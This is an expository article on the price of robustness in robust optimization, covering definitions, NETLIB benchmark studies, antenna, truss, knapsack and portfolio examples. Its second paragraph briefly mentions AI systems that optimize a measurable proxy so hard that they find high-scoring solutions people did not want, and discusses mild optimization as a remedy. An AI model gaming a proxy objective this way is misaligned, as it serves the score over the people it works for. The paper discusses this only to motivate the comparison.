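# The measured price of robustness in optimization, and what it suggests about the cost of weaker AI optimization

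## What the price of robustness is and how it is measured

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems with uncertain data. An ordinary optimizer takes a list of numbers (prices, demands, travel times, material strengths), treats them as exact and returns the best plan for them. A robust optimizer takes a range of possible values and returns the best plan that works anywhere in that range. If the original numbers turn out to be right, the robust plan usually earns less or costs more than the ordinary one, because it also has to work for the other values in the range. Operations researchers call this loss the price of robustness. Since the late 1990s they have measured it on problems including factory planning, radiotherapy and bridge design.

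A similar trade-off comes up in AI safety. An AI system usually pursues a measurable goal that stands in for what people want, and a very hard search for the maximum of that goal can produce solutions that score well but aren't what people want. Some researchers therefore propose that AI systems should deliberately optimize less hard, an idea called mild optimization. For many tasks a good answer is almost as useful as the best one, so the loss would be small. Other tasks need near-optimal answers, and how much worse the results would be with weaker optimization is largely unmeasured. Robust optimization at least provides figures from cases where people knowingly accepted a worse score for safety. The comparison is limited, however, because a robust optimizer searches as hard as any other, but for a more cautious plan.

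### Definitions

The definitions are simplest for a linear problem. A plan x is a list of quantities to buy, make or ship. The vector c holds their unit costs, and each row of Ax ≤ b is one constraint, for example a limit on storage space or working hours. The subscript 0 marks best estimates. The **nominal problem** is then:

minimize c₀ᵀx subject to A₀x ≤ b₀

The goal is to find a plan that minimizes the objective and satisfies the constraints when every uncertain number equals its best estimate. Goerigk and Schöbel (2015) point out in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* that this estimate can be a measured value, the most likely forecast or, for long-lived decisions, an average environment.

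The **uncertainty set** U describes how far the true data may lie from the estimates:

U = { (c₀, A₀, b₀) + ζ₁D₁ + … + ζ_L D_L : ζ ∈ Z }

The data can shift in L basic directions, D₁ to D_L, by any combination of amounts ζ in a region Z that the planner chooses. Z may be a box, in which each amount varies freely over its own interval, or an ellipsoid, which leaves out the corners where many amounts are extreme together. A third common choice limits how many coefficients can be wrong at once (the "budget of uncertainty").

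The **robust counterpart** asks for one plan that survives the whole set:

minimize t subject to cᵀx ≤ t and Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) ∈ U

The goal is to find the plan with the lowest guaranteed cost t among those that satisfy the constraints for all data in U. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) explicitly states three assumptions behind this formula. The planner must set every number in x before the true data are known, is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside U, and cannot tolerate any constraint violation when they do. Later work relaxes each of these assumptions, usually to reduce the price of robustness.

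The formula contains infinitely many constraints, one for each point of U, but for simple sets they collapse into a single one. Write an uncertain constraint as (a + Pζ)ᵀx ≤ d, where a holds the best estimates and P the possible deviations. For a box in which each ζ runs from −1 to 1, Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, give the equivalent constraint

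aᵀx + ‖Pᵀx‖₁ ≤ d

The first term is the nominal constraint. The second is a buffer, the capacity that the plan must leave unused in case the data turn out badly. For a box, the buffer equals the sum of all the individual deviations. For an ellipsoid of radius 1, it equals the square root of the sum of their squares. If 100 deviations can each shift the constraint by one unit, the box requires a buffer of 100 units and the ellipsoid a buffer of 10. A price of robustness therefore means little unless one knows which uncertainty set was used.

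A **chance constraint** replaces the set with a probability:

minimize t subject to Prob( cᵀx ≤ t and Ax ≤ b ) ≥ 1 − ε

The planner looks for the plan with the lowest cost t that stays within that cost and satisfies the constraints with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the plan may fail one time in twenty. This is often less conservative than protecting against everything in U, but Ben-Tal and colleagues attach conditions. The data must really be random, the planner must know their distribution at least roughly, and a probabilistic guarantee must mean something to the people who depend on it. They doubt that pensions meet the last condition, because each saver goes through the "pension fund lottery" only once, while a weekly lottery player takes part in hundreds of draws. If the planner knows only that the data stay within U, and requires the constraints to hold under every distribution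 on U, the problem becomes the robust counterpart again.

### Early history

Charnes, Cooper and Symonds introduced chance constraints in 1958. Robust linear programming began in 1973 with a technical note by A. L. Soyster, which let each column of the constraint matrix lie anywhere in a given convex set and required the plan to work for every possible choice of columns. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski later described this as the most conservative version of the approach. Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two publications on the subject in the two decades after Soyster's note.

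From the 1930s, designers of feedback amplifiers used stability margins to measure how much extra gain a circuit could take before it became unstable. By the early 1990s, control theorists had extended this worst-case thinking to systems with many inputs and outputs. Much of the motivation for modern robust optimization came from control theorists, according to *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008).

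The revival came around 1997, from several groups at nearly the same time. Kouvelis and Yu worked on discrete problems. El Ghaoui and Lebret treated least-squares fitting with uncertain data in 1997, and with Oustry they extended the approach to semidefinite programs, a broad class of convex problems, in 1998. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) laid out the general theory. Its main contribution was to show that the robust counterpart of a linear program with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set is a conic quadratic program, which the interior-point algorithms of the time could already solve efficiently. The paper also shows that for quadratic constraints and an uncertainty set formed by the intersection of several ellipsoids, the robust counterpart is NP-hard, which in practice rules out exact solution at large scale.

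The phrase "price of robustness" comes from the title of a 2004 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. It soon became common, and people now use it for at least three different quantities.

### Three measures of the price

Suppose a company can choose between two plans. The nominal plan costs 100 on paper, but half the time the data turn out badly and the company pays a penalty of 20, so the average cost is 100 + ½ × 20 = 110. The robust plan costs 105 whatever happens.

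**The gap between optimal values.** One solves the nominal problem, solves the robust counterpart and compares the two optimal values. Here they are 100 and 105, so the price is 5%. This is the easiest figure to compute, because it needs only the two solver outputs, and it is also the one about which theory has most to offer. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove a bound for problems with a bounded feasible region and constraints that are linear in the plan:

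robust optimum ≤ nominal optimum + 2R / (1 + κ)

R is the difference between the worst and best objective values among all plans feasible under the nominal data. The feasibility margin κ is large when plans well inside the feasible region could withstand errors many times larger than those in the uncertainty set. With κ = 99, the gap is at most 2% of R. If the region has some room to spare, the gap shrinks in proportion to the errors as they approach zero.

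Without that room, the gap can jump. Their counterexample minimizes a single variable x subject to x + 1 ≥ 0 and 0·x ≥ 0. The second constraint always holds, so the optimum is −1. If the coefficient 0 may be slightly wrong in either direction, x must satisfy δx ≥ 0 for both positive and negative δ, so x must be 0. The optimum moves from −1 to 0 whether the possible error is one in a billion or one in ten.

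**The loss under nominal data.** This measures how much worse the robust plan does than the nominal plan if the best estimates are right. In the example, the robust plan costs 105 in every case, so the loss is again 5%.

These two figures often agree, but not always. They agree when the objective is certain and the planner fixes everything in advance, because the robust plan then costs the same under all data. They can differ when unit costs are uncertain. For example, if the nominal optimum is 100 and the robust plan costs 105 at the estimated prices and 112 at the worst prices in the set, the gap between optimal values is 12%, while the loss under nominal data is 5%. A reader who mistakes the gap for the loss will think protection costs more than twice what it does under nominal data.

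The nominal and worst-case values also differ when some decisions can wait. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) considers chemical plants, where engineers must fix the equipment early but can still change temperatures and flow rates during operation. The paper defines the price as the loss in the nominal scenario. To compute it, the method keeps the robust equipment fixed, sets the uncertain parameters to their nominal values and optimizes the operating conditions again. The result is generally better than the worst-case value that the robust optimization guarantees, and the paper distinguishes the two values. Because a plant has several goals, such as cost, quality and emissions, the price is a list with one entry for each goal.

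A robust counterpart often has many optimal plans with the same worst case, and a solver returns whichever it finds first. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy by Iancu and Trichakis, which is to optimize a second time for the nominal scenario without letting the worst case get worse. A study that skips this step can report a loss that the planner could have avoided while keeping the same worst case.

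Some planners prefer to limit the loss beforehand. In "light robustness", which Goerigk and Schöbel trace to railway timetabling, the planner sets a limit ρ on how far the plan may fall short of the nominal optimum, then looks for the plan within that limit that violates its constraints least. A timetable that met every announced arrival whatever happened would need very long buffer times. Passengers would rather have short journeys on normal days and as much reliability as the remaining slack allows.

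**The difference under realistic data.** The last measure compares what the two plans cost in practice, including any costs when the nominal plan fails. The nominal plan costs 110 and the robust plan 105, so the robust plan saves the company 5 out of 110, or about 4.5%. Its price of robustness is still 5% because that figure is relative to a cost of 100, which the company would see only half the time.

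This measure can change sign. If the nominal plan fails with probability p and each failure costs L, the robust plan saves pL − 5 on average. If p is one half, the robust plan pays for itself once a failure costs more than 10. If a failure costs 20, it pays for itself once failures occur more than a quarter of the time. Below these values, the company would do better on average to use the nominal plan and accept the failures.

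A textbook problem from Ben-Tal and colleagues illustrates all three measures. A drug maker with a budget of 100,000 dollars can extract an active agent from two raw materials. The second is slightly cheaper per gram of agent (9,995 dollars against 10,000), so the nominal plan buys only that one, makes 17,552 packs and earns 8,820 dollars if the agent content is exactly nominal. But the agent content of the second material varies by 2% either way, compared with 0.5% for the first. The robust plan therefore buys only the first material, makes 17,467 packs and earns 8,295 dollars. The first two measures both give a price of robustness of 5.95%, because the uncertainty does not affect costs or selling prices.

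If the agent content is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom of its range, the nominal plan runs short of agent half the time. The company then cuts production by 2%, and profit drops by 21% to 6,929 dollars. The two outcomes average about 7,875 dollars, some 11% below the nominal plan's projected profit, so the robust plan earns roughly 5% more on average. A 2% error in one input reduces profit by a fifth because the margin was already thin. The mechanism is real, although this is a toy problem with a convenient distribution.

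Decision makers would most like to know the difference under realistic data, but it is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide what realistic data are. Gorissen and colleagues recommend simulation and warn that the test set should reflect real conditions, even if the planner optimized against a different set. The result also depends on the probability distribution, so they advise checking the comparison under more than one when the distribution is only vaguely known.

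Bertsimas and colleagues show that the measured price of robustness can depend heavily on the test data. They used 300 past monthly returns to divide an investor's money among ten assets and cash. Some portfolios came from an exact stochastic program, which treats the historical record as the true distribution and finds the lowest probability of loss for a given expected return. Others came from robust problems with three kinds of uncertainty set. On the historical data, the exact portfolios necessarily had the lowest probability of loss, but their largest advantage over the better robust ones was only about 2–3%. The researchers then altered every past return by a random factor of up to 2% and tested the same portfolios again. This time, at least one robust portfolio beat the exact one at each of the eight return levels. The noise hardly affected the robust portfolios that had looked too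 cautious on the original data. This was a single random trial, but the researchers call such results typical.

Often nobody can estimate the damage a failure would do, so the price of robustness can only be measured by how much worse the robust plan performs on paper. Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, planned relief deliveries in the Philippines around a 2022 typhoon. Their robust plan spread the trucks over more roads, which cut the load on the busiest road link from 31 trucks to 22. Deliveries started more slowly, but both plans had completed about 90% of them after 350 to 400 minutes. Kilb and colleagues call this a modest price and stress that it depends on the network and the data. The price would be high where the only alternative route is a long detour. This measure doesn't count the water that would not arrive if the main highway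 flooded. To include it, a planner would need the probability of a flood on that stretch of road, and the robust method was chosen because no such number was available.

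## Benchmark linear programs, an antenna and a truss

A single drug maker or relief operation can't show how much protection against uncertainty usually worsens the objective value. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection for testing optimization software. It studied how badly ordinary solutions fail when the data are slightly wrong, and how much the objective value worsens when solutions are protected against such errors.

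### The NETLIB study

A NETLIB file contains coefficients but no information about their accuracy, so the researchers had to infer it from the numbers. A coefficient of 1 usually reflects the structure of a problem, such as each truck needing one driver. A coefficient such as −8.598819 looks like a measurement or an estimate, since hardly anyone knows a technological process to seven digits. As Ben-Tal and colleagues explain, the study treated a coefficient as exact if it equals a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. It treated all other coefficients in inequality constraints as uncertain, but all coefficients in equality constraints as exact. A plan fixed in advance can rarely satisfy an equation for a whole range of coefficients, so uncertainty there would have left many problems without any robust plan.

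The researchers computed each nominal solution with the commercial solver CPLEX, randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01% and checked the constraints again. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side (the number that sets the limit). The violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13, and it reached 210,000% in the problem PILOT4.

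PILOT4, to which Bertsimas and Sim later applied their budget of uncertainty, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint, which Ben-Tal and colleagues print in full, requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.4. In the nominal solution, one positive term adds about 104,958 and seven negative terms subtract about 104,935, so the sum meets the limit exactly. If the seven uncertain coefficients are all 0.1% larger in size than in the file, the sum falls by 104.9, about 450% of the required 23.4. Independent random errors of up to 0.1% partly cancel, but the constraint still fails half the time, and in 18% of trials it fails by more than 150% of the limit.

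The researchers then solved robust counterparts of the problems that failed the test. They used two uncertainty sets, an ellipsoid and an interval set (the box from the previous section), which gave similar results. With protection against errors of 0.1%, no problem lost more than 1% of its objective value. Some of the nominal solutions had broken down in the test at errors of 0.01%.

### Larger errors

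Errors of 0.1% are small for most practical data. A demand forecast can easily be off by 10%. Roos and den Hertog (2018), in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, report that the original study also tried errors of 1%. At that level, 27 nominal solutions severely violated a constraint, and some robust plans cost up to 10% more than the nominal ones.

The price seems to grow in proportion to the errors. When Roos and den Hertog made the errors ten times larger on a selection of problems, the price also rose tenfold. If this holds generally, a price of up to 1% at errors of 0.1% is consistent with a price of up to 10% at errors of 1%. In both cases, the objective lost about ten times the percentage error in the data in the worst problems. The 1% price looked negligible only because the errors were so small.

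Protection against errors worsened the objective much less in most problems than in the worst ones. With 1% errors in the coefficients, Roos and den Hertog found 46 problems in which the nominal solution could violate a constraint. Full protection worsened the objective by less than 1% in 29 of them and by between 1.6% and 5.1% in another 12. The remaining five had no robust plan. With 1% errors in the right-hand sides, five of 61 problems had no robust plan, and the largest loss among the others was 9.1%. The loss therefore grows in proportion to the error only up to some error level, above which no robust plan exists and the loss can't be expressed as a percentage.

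Often the last part of the protection accounts for most of the loss in the objective. Roos and den Hertog measured partial protection by the expected violation, summed over all constraints, under the least favourable probability distribution consistent with what the planner knows. For GREENBEA, a large refinery model, full protection meant giving up 5.1% of the objective, but giving up only 0.1% removed 84% of the expected violation. GREENBEA also has several nominal solutions with the same optimal value, and one of them has about half the expected violation of the one the solver returned. Partial protection was less effective for PILOT4, where giving up 1% of the objective removed 53% of the expected violation and full protection meant giving up 3.6%.

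### How far NETLIB represents practice

Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, describes the NETLIB problems as mostly of real-world origin. The contributors' notes in Netlib's *LP/DATA README* broadly support this, with problems about refineries, airline fleets, forestry and aircraft flap settings, though also a pure mathematics problem about dividing up a six-dimensional cube. But developers assembled the collection to test solvers, and several contributors describe their problems as unusually hard to solve, so it isn't a sample of typical planning problems.

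Some of the problems are also closely related. GREENBEA and GREENBEB differ only in the bounds on their variables, and three forestry problems are versions of one model with different numbers of possible forest fires. The overlap matters most among the problems that robustness affected most. In the experiment with 1% coefficient errors, robustness worsened the objective by more than 1% in 17 problems or left them with no robust plan. Those 17 include all seven PILOT models. A collection with fewer models of this kind would have made the loss from robustness look smaller.

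The study's choice of uncertain coefficients is also open to doubt. It would treat 0.5 as certain and 0.946049 as uncertain, even though 0.5 may be a planner's rough estimate and 0.946049 an exact conversion factor. The study also ignored possible errors in equality constraints, such as those that balance the materials entering and leaving a process, so it may have missed part of the price of robustness.

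Finally, the price of robustness, as a percentage, depends on what the objective includes. If a robust plan raises variable costs from 100 to 105, its price is 5%. If the model also counts a fixed cost of 900, the price falls to 0.5%. Modelers sometimes leave out such constants, as the contributor of one airline problem did before submitting it. Prices below 1% across dozens of models are still good evidence that protecting against small errors often worsens the objective only slightly. They are much weaker evidence about errors of 10% or 20%, for which the NETLIB experiments provide no figures.

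### The antenna

An antenna design by Ben-Tal and colleagues has a far higher price on paper. The antenna consists of 40 concentric rings with radii from 0.1 to 4 wavelengths. The engineer chooses a weight xⱼ for each ring, which sets the amplification of its signal. At an angle θ above the plane of the rings, the antenna's response is

D(θ) = x₁D₁(θ) + … + x₄₀D₄₀(θ)

where Dⱼ is the known response of ring j. The engineer wants D to stay between 0.9 and 1 for angles from 77° to 90°, and as close to zero as possible from 0° to 70°. The objective to minimize is the sidelobe level, which is the largest size of D(θ) between 0° and 70°. On a finite grid of angles this is an ordinary linear program, and its nominal optimum is 0.018.

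No engineer can set 40 physical devices exactly. The researchers therefore multiplied each weight by its own random factor between 0.999 and 1.001 and repeated this 100 times. The sidelobe level came out between 97 and 536, although the main beam should have a strength of about 1. An error in a weight has the same effect as an error in the coefficient next to it, because the two appear only as a product. The same robust methods therefore apply, and the researchers computed two robust designs for errors of up to 0.1%:

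| Design | Sidelobe level without errors | With errors up to 0.1% | With errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, interval set | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

Both robust designs also coped with random errors of 2%, twenty times larger than those they were meant for. The ellipsoidal design missed the limits on its main beam by at most 0.009, and the interval design stayed within them.

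The nominal antenna fails for the same reason as PILOT4. If errors of at most 0.1% can raise the sidelobe level to 536, the sizes of the 40 terms xⱼDⱼ(θ) must add up to roughly 536,000 or more at some angle. Without errors, the terms cancel to within 0.018. The interval design can't rely on such cancellation, because its sidelobe level of 0.110 has to include a buffer of 0.1% of the summed sizes. The sizes therefore add up to at most 110 at any angle up to 70°.

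### An unattainable baseline

The ellipsoidal design has 3.6 times the sidelobe level of the nominal one, so the price of robustness is about 260%. But the nominal level assumes that the weights are set exactly, which nobody can do in practice. The deviations shrink in proportion to the errors in the weights, so an engineer would have to set the weights to about one part in a million or better for the nominal design to match 0.065. With errors of one part in a thousand, the nominal design has a sidelobe level of at least 97, almost 1,500 times the ellipsoidal design's level of about 0.065.

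Nemirovski reaches the same conclusion with a smaller antenna of ten elements. Its nominal design sends 85% of its energy into a narrow cone around the vertical when the weights are exact, but weight errors of just 0.01% reduce the average share to 16%.

The effect was milder but still clear when Ben-Tal and colleagues designed the 40-ring antenna to minimize the root-mean-square deviation from an ideal response instead of the largest sidelobe. Without errors, the deviation was 0.014 for the nominal design and 0.025 for the robust one, which is 79% higher. With errors of 0.1%, the nominal design's deviation rose to between 0.17 and 0.89, while the robust design's stayed at about 0.025 even with errors of 2%.

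This argument applies only when errors are certain to occur and the nominal plan can't survive them. If a forecast has a fair chance of being almost right, or if a manager can cheaply repair the plan once the data are known, the nominal value is more or less achievable and the loss from choosing a robust plan is real. The cost of repair depends on the problem, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn in *Robust linear Optimization* that some nominal solutions need a complete redesign before they satisfy the constraints again. The antenna's engineer also has options besides the two robust designs, such as more accurate amplifiers. To measure the price of robustness fairly, we would compare the robust design with the best one that somebody could actually build.

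### Interval and ellipsoidal sets

The two robust antennas perform differently because they hold back different buffers. For weight errors of at most a fraction ε, the buffers at angle θ are:

interval set: ε · ( |x₁D₁(θ)| + … + |x₄₀D₄₀(θ)| )

ellipsoidal set: Ω · ε · √( x₁²D₁(θ)² + … + x₄₀²D₄₀(θ)² )

The planner sets the size of the ellipsoid with the safety parameter Ω. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of violating the constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2). With Ω = 6, this bound is less than 2 in 100 million.

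An ellipsoidal uncertainty set needs a smaller buffer than an interval set only when many errors matter. For n terms of equal size, the interval buffer grows like n and the ellipsoidal buffer like Ω√n, so with Ω = 6 the ellipsoidal buffer is smaller only for more than 36 terms. The PILOT4 constraint has seven uncertain terms in its nominal solution, so an ellipsoid of this size would need a larger buffer there than the intervals do. Constraints with few active terms may be one reason why the two sets gave such similar results on NETLIB.

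With hundreds of terms the difference becomes large. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider 300 assets with expected yearly returns from 4% to 100%, where assets with higher expected returns are riskier and have lower worst cases. An investor using the interval set therefore puts everything into savings at 4%, while one using the ellipsoidal set holds a mixture. With Ω = 6, even an equal split across all 300 assets guarantees a return of about 29%, apart from the tiny probability above, and the optimal mixture does at least as well. This guarantee requires independent returns, but real assets often fall together. An investor who ignores this finds a low price of robustness because the uncertainty set leaves out the dangerous cases.

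### The truss

A truss is a framework of thin bars joined at nodes, as in many bridges and cranes. Ben-Tal and colleagues designed a flat arm on a 9 × 9 grid of nodes, with the nodes on the left edge fixed. The engineer divides a given amount of material among the possible bars to minimize compliance, a measure of how far the truss gives way under a load.

The nominal design has a compliance of 1.000 under the main load, in scaled units. A different load 1% as large can produce a compliance 17 times higher, because the nominal truss has almost no stiffness against forces that the engineer left out of the problem. Compliance grows with the square of the load, so increasing this second load to 10% of the main load would raise the compliance to 1,700.

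For the robust design, the researchers kept the 12 nodes that the nominal truss uses. Their uncertainty set was the smallest ellipsoid containing the main load and all loads up to 10% as large at those nodes. Compliance under the main load rose from 1.000 to 1.002. The worst compliance over the set fell from more than 3,360 to 1.003.

The truss can be made robust with so little loss of stiffness because many trusses carry the main load almost equally well. Suppose an engineer takes 0.24% of the material from every bar of the nominal truss. Stiffness is proportional to the amount of material, so compliance under the main load rises by about 0.24%, which matches the unrounded increase for the robust design. The engineer can use the freed material to brace the truss in other directions, and extra bars never make it less stiff. The actual robust truss may distribute its material differently,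 but the calculation shows how little stiffness under the main load has to be given up for bracing. A nominal optimizer would reject this exchange because it considers only the main load. The antenna seems to have had no such nearly equivalent design. Once it could no longer rely on huge weights that cancel each other, the best sidelobe level was several times higher.

The small loss in performance also depends on which errors the engineer expects. A small amount of material in the right places can brace a truss against small forces from new directions. But if the main load were 10% larger than planned, any given truss would have 21% higher compliance, and rearranging the same material could not bring it back to 1.000.

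## Knapsack and portfolio problems with a limited number of bad coefficients

An ellipsoidal set leaves out the extreme cases that an interval set includes, but it makes the robust counterpart nonlinear, which is awkward when some decisions are yes or no, such as whether to load a parcel. *The Price of Robustness*, the 2004 paper by Bertsimas and Sim, introduced an uncertainty set that also leaves out the extreme cases but keeps the problem linear.

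### The budget of uncertainty

Take a single constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, in which the true value of each coefficient may differ from the estimate aⱼ by up to âⱼ in either direction. The planner chooses a number Γ between 0 and n, the **budget of uncertainty**, and requires the constraint to hold whenever at most Γ coefficients differ from their estimates. In the worst case, the Γ coefficients with the largest effect all move in the wrong direction. The plan therefore needs a buffer of

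β(x, Γ) = sum of the Γ largest among â₁|x₁|, …, âₙ|xₙ|

Bertsimas and Sim call this the protection of the constraint. With Γ = 0 there is no buffer, so the constraint is the nominal one. With Γ = n the buffer is the same as for the interval set. Γ need not be a whole number. With Γ = 2.5, for example, two coefficients can take their worst values and a third can move halfway to its worst value.

The buffer isn't linear in x, because the plan itself determines which terms are the largest. A solver could include one linear constraint for every possible choice of Γ coefficients, but for 10 out of 100 that would mean about 17 trillion constraints. Bertsimas and Sim avoid this with linear programming duality. For a fixed plan, the buffer is the optimal value of a small linear program, in which zⱼ is the fraction of its largest deviation that coefficient j takes:

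maximize â₁|x₁|z₁ + … + âₙ|xₙ|zₙ subject to z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1

Every linear program of this kind has a dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is:

minimize Γλ + p₁ + … + pₙ subject to λ + pⱼ ≥ âⱼ|xⱼ|, λ ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0

Any λ and p that satisfy these conditions give a total at least as large as the buffer, and the best choice gives exactly the buffer. The planner can therefore write the robust constraint as

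a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + Γλ + p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ b

and let the solver choose λ and p together with the plan. Suppose the four possible deviations are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and Γ = 2, so the buffer is 5 + 3 = 8. With λ = 3, the first term is 2 × 3 = 6, and only the largest deviation exceeds λ, by 2, which again gives 8. With λ = 4 the total would be 9, which is safe but wastes one unit of capacity.

The robust problem has somewhat more variables and constraints than the nominal one, but all are linear. Software that solves a nominal problem with yes-or-no decisions can also solve its robust version.

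### The remaining risk

If more than Γ coefficients turn out wrong, the constraint can fail. Bertsimas and Sim bound the probability of failure, assuming only that the errors are independent and that each is symmetric around zero.

The argument starts from the fact that the buffer covers the Γ largest deviations in full. Each of the others is at most as large as the smallest one covered. If we divide all deviations by that smallest one, the constraint can fail only if a weighted sum of the n errors reaches Γ, where each error lies between −1 and 1 and no weight exceeds 1. The least favourable case has all weights equal to 1 and every error at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The bound is then the probability that heads outnumber tails by at least Γ in n coin tosses. This difference has a standard deviation of √n, so for large n the bound is approximately

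1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. For a risk of 1%, Γ must be about 1 + 2.33√n. Bertsimas and Sim computed the required budgets from the more exact formula:

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ for a risk below 1% | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

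A cruder bound, exp(−Γ²/2n), is easier to prove, but a planner who relied on it would need a budget of 30.3 instead of 24.3 for 100 coefficients, and would hold back a larger buffer only because the proof is weaker.

Linearity can also make the buffer larger. When all deviations are equal, the budget set and an ellipsoid with the same crude bound need the same buffer. But if all but Γ of the n coefficients have almost no effect, the budget set still covers those Γ in full, and its buffer can exceed the ellipsoid's by a factor that grows like the fourth root of n. It can be smaller than the ellipsoid's only by a constant factor. Bertsimas and Sim found that the two buffers are of the same order for randomly chosen deviations, and they regard the comparison as inconclusive.

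### Parcels on a lorry

Suppose a lorry can carry 1,000 kg and each parcel weighs 10 kg, give or take 1 kg. The nominal plan loads 100 parcels. The fully protected plan loads 90, which keeps the lorry within its limit even if every parcel weighs 11 kg.

If the planner accepts a 1% risk of overloading, a load of n parcels needs a buffer of about 1 + 2.33√n kg. For 97 parcels the buffer is 24 kg and the total is 994 kg, which is within the limit. For 98 parcels the total would be 1,004 kg, which is over it. The planner therefore loads 97 parcels and gives up 3% of the nominal load instead of 10%.

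With a capacity of 20,000 kg, the nominal plan loads 2,000 parcels. At the same 1% risk, the planner can load 1,989, a loss of 0.55%, with a buffer of about 105 kg. Full protection would allow 1,818, a loss of 9.1%. The capacity is 20 times larger but the buffer is only about 4.4 times larger, because independent errors partly cancel and their total grows with √n. A lorry with a capacity of 100 kg carries too few parcels for much cancellation, so it can take nine both at a 1% risk and under full protection.

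These results assume that the errors in the parcels' weights are independent. Suppose instead that the depot's scale is off, so that every parcel has the same error, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 kg. The lorry with 97 parcels is then overloaded whenever the error exceeds 0.31 kg, which happens 35% of the time. The large lorry has only 110 kg to spare for 1,989 parcels, so it is overloaded whenever the error exceeds 0.055 kg, which happens 47% of the time. The large lorry is therefore overloaded more often, even though its plan has the lower price of robustness.

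A small error shared by all the parcels can make overloading common. If the parcels on the large lorry share an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, in addition to their individual errors, the total weight has a standard deviation of about 200 kg, and the lorry is overloaded more than a quarter of the time.

In Bertsimas and Sim's variant for correlated data, the planner lists the independent sources of error, such as the scale or the weather, states how strongly each affects every coefficient, and applies the budget to the sources. The bound then depends on the number of sources rather than the number of coefficients. With five or fewer sources, limiting the risk to 1% requires full protection against all of them. If the scale is the only source, the plan returns to 90 parcels.

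### A knapsack with 200 items

In a knapsack problem, the planner chooses items with the highest total value that fit within a weight limit. Bertsimas and Sim generated one random problem with 200 items, a limit of 4,000, nominal weights between 20 and 29 and values between 16 and 77. Each weight could be wrong by up to 10%. They solved the problem for many values of Γ:

| Γ | Bound on the risk of overloading | Value lost |
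|---|---|---|
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| 48.1 | 0.044% | 1.98% |
| 59.4 | 0.0018% | 2.43% |
| Full protection | 0 | 5.5% |

Each step from one partial budget to the next raises Γ by about 11 and lowers the plan's value by a further 0.45% (for linear programs, the dual solution gives this rate directly). Each step also cuts the risk by a larger factor than the one before, with the first leaving a quarter of the previous risk and the last less than a twentieth. Eliminating the remaining 0.0018% risk then lowers the plan's value by more than all the earlier protection did.

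Even full protection causes a smaller percentage loss here than in the parcel example. Raising all weights by 10% has the same effect as cutting the capacity by 9.1%. The parcels were identical, so the planner lost 9.1% of the load, apart from rounding. In the knapsack problem, the planner can leave out the items with the least value for their weight, so the total value falls by only 5.5%.

The results above come from a single instance with many small items. *On the Robust Knapsack Problem* (Monaci and Pferschy, 2013) determines the exact worst possible ratio between the robust and the nominal optimum for all combinations of the parameters. A small example shows that the loss can be much larger than in that instance. Suppose a lorry can carry 100 kg and there are two equally valuable crates of 50 kg, each of which may be 0.5 kg heavier. The nominal plan loads both crates, but the robust plan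 with Γ = 1 can load only one. Protecting against a 1% error in a crate's weight therefore halves the value of the load, and protecting against an error of one gram would halve it too.

Monaci and Pferschy also analyzed the fractional version, in which the planner may load any part of an item. If no weight is off by more than a fraction δ, the planner can always shrink the nominal load by a factor of 1 + δ, so the loss is at most δ/(1 + δ), or about 1% for the crates. The loss of one half occurs only because the planner can't load part of a crate.

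Robustness adds little computing time. *The Price of Robustness* reports between 0.05 and 50 seconds per problem on a 400 MHz computer. Monaci, Pferschy and Serafini, in *Exact Solution of the Robust Knapsack Problem*, later solved instances with up to 5,000 items. Their algorithm first sorts the items by how much their weight might increase, largest increase first. As it fills the knapsack in this order, it counts the first Γ items it packs at their maximum weight and all later ones at their nominal weight. Because of the sorting, those first Γ items are always the worst ones in the load, so the algorithm never has to compare different sets of bad items.

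### A portfolio of 150 stocks

In the second experiment, the uncertainty affects the objective. Bertsimas and Sim use an example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski in which an investor divides a sum among 150 stocks. Expected returns rise from about 1.15 dollars per dollar invested for stock 1 to 1.20 for stock 150, but the possible deviation in either direction also rises, from about 0.024 to 0.29. The investor maximizes the return that remains after the Γ most harmful deviations.

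Bertsimas and Sim then simulated each portfolio 10,000 times. Every stock independently took its highest or lowest return with equal probability.

| Γ | Expected return | Lowest simulated return | Highest simulated return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 0.911 | 1.489 | 0.289 |
| 5 | 1.184 | 1.093 | 1.287 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 1.178 | 1.108 | 1.262 | 0.019 |
| 20 to 40 | 1.168 | 1.125 | 1.223 | 0.013 |
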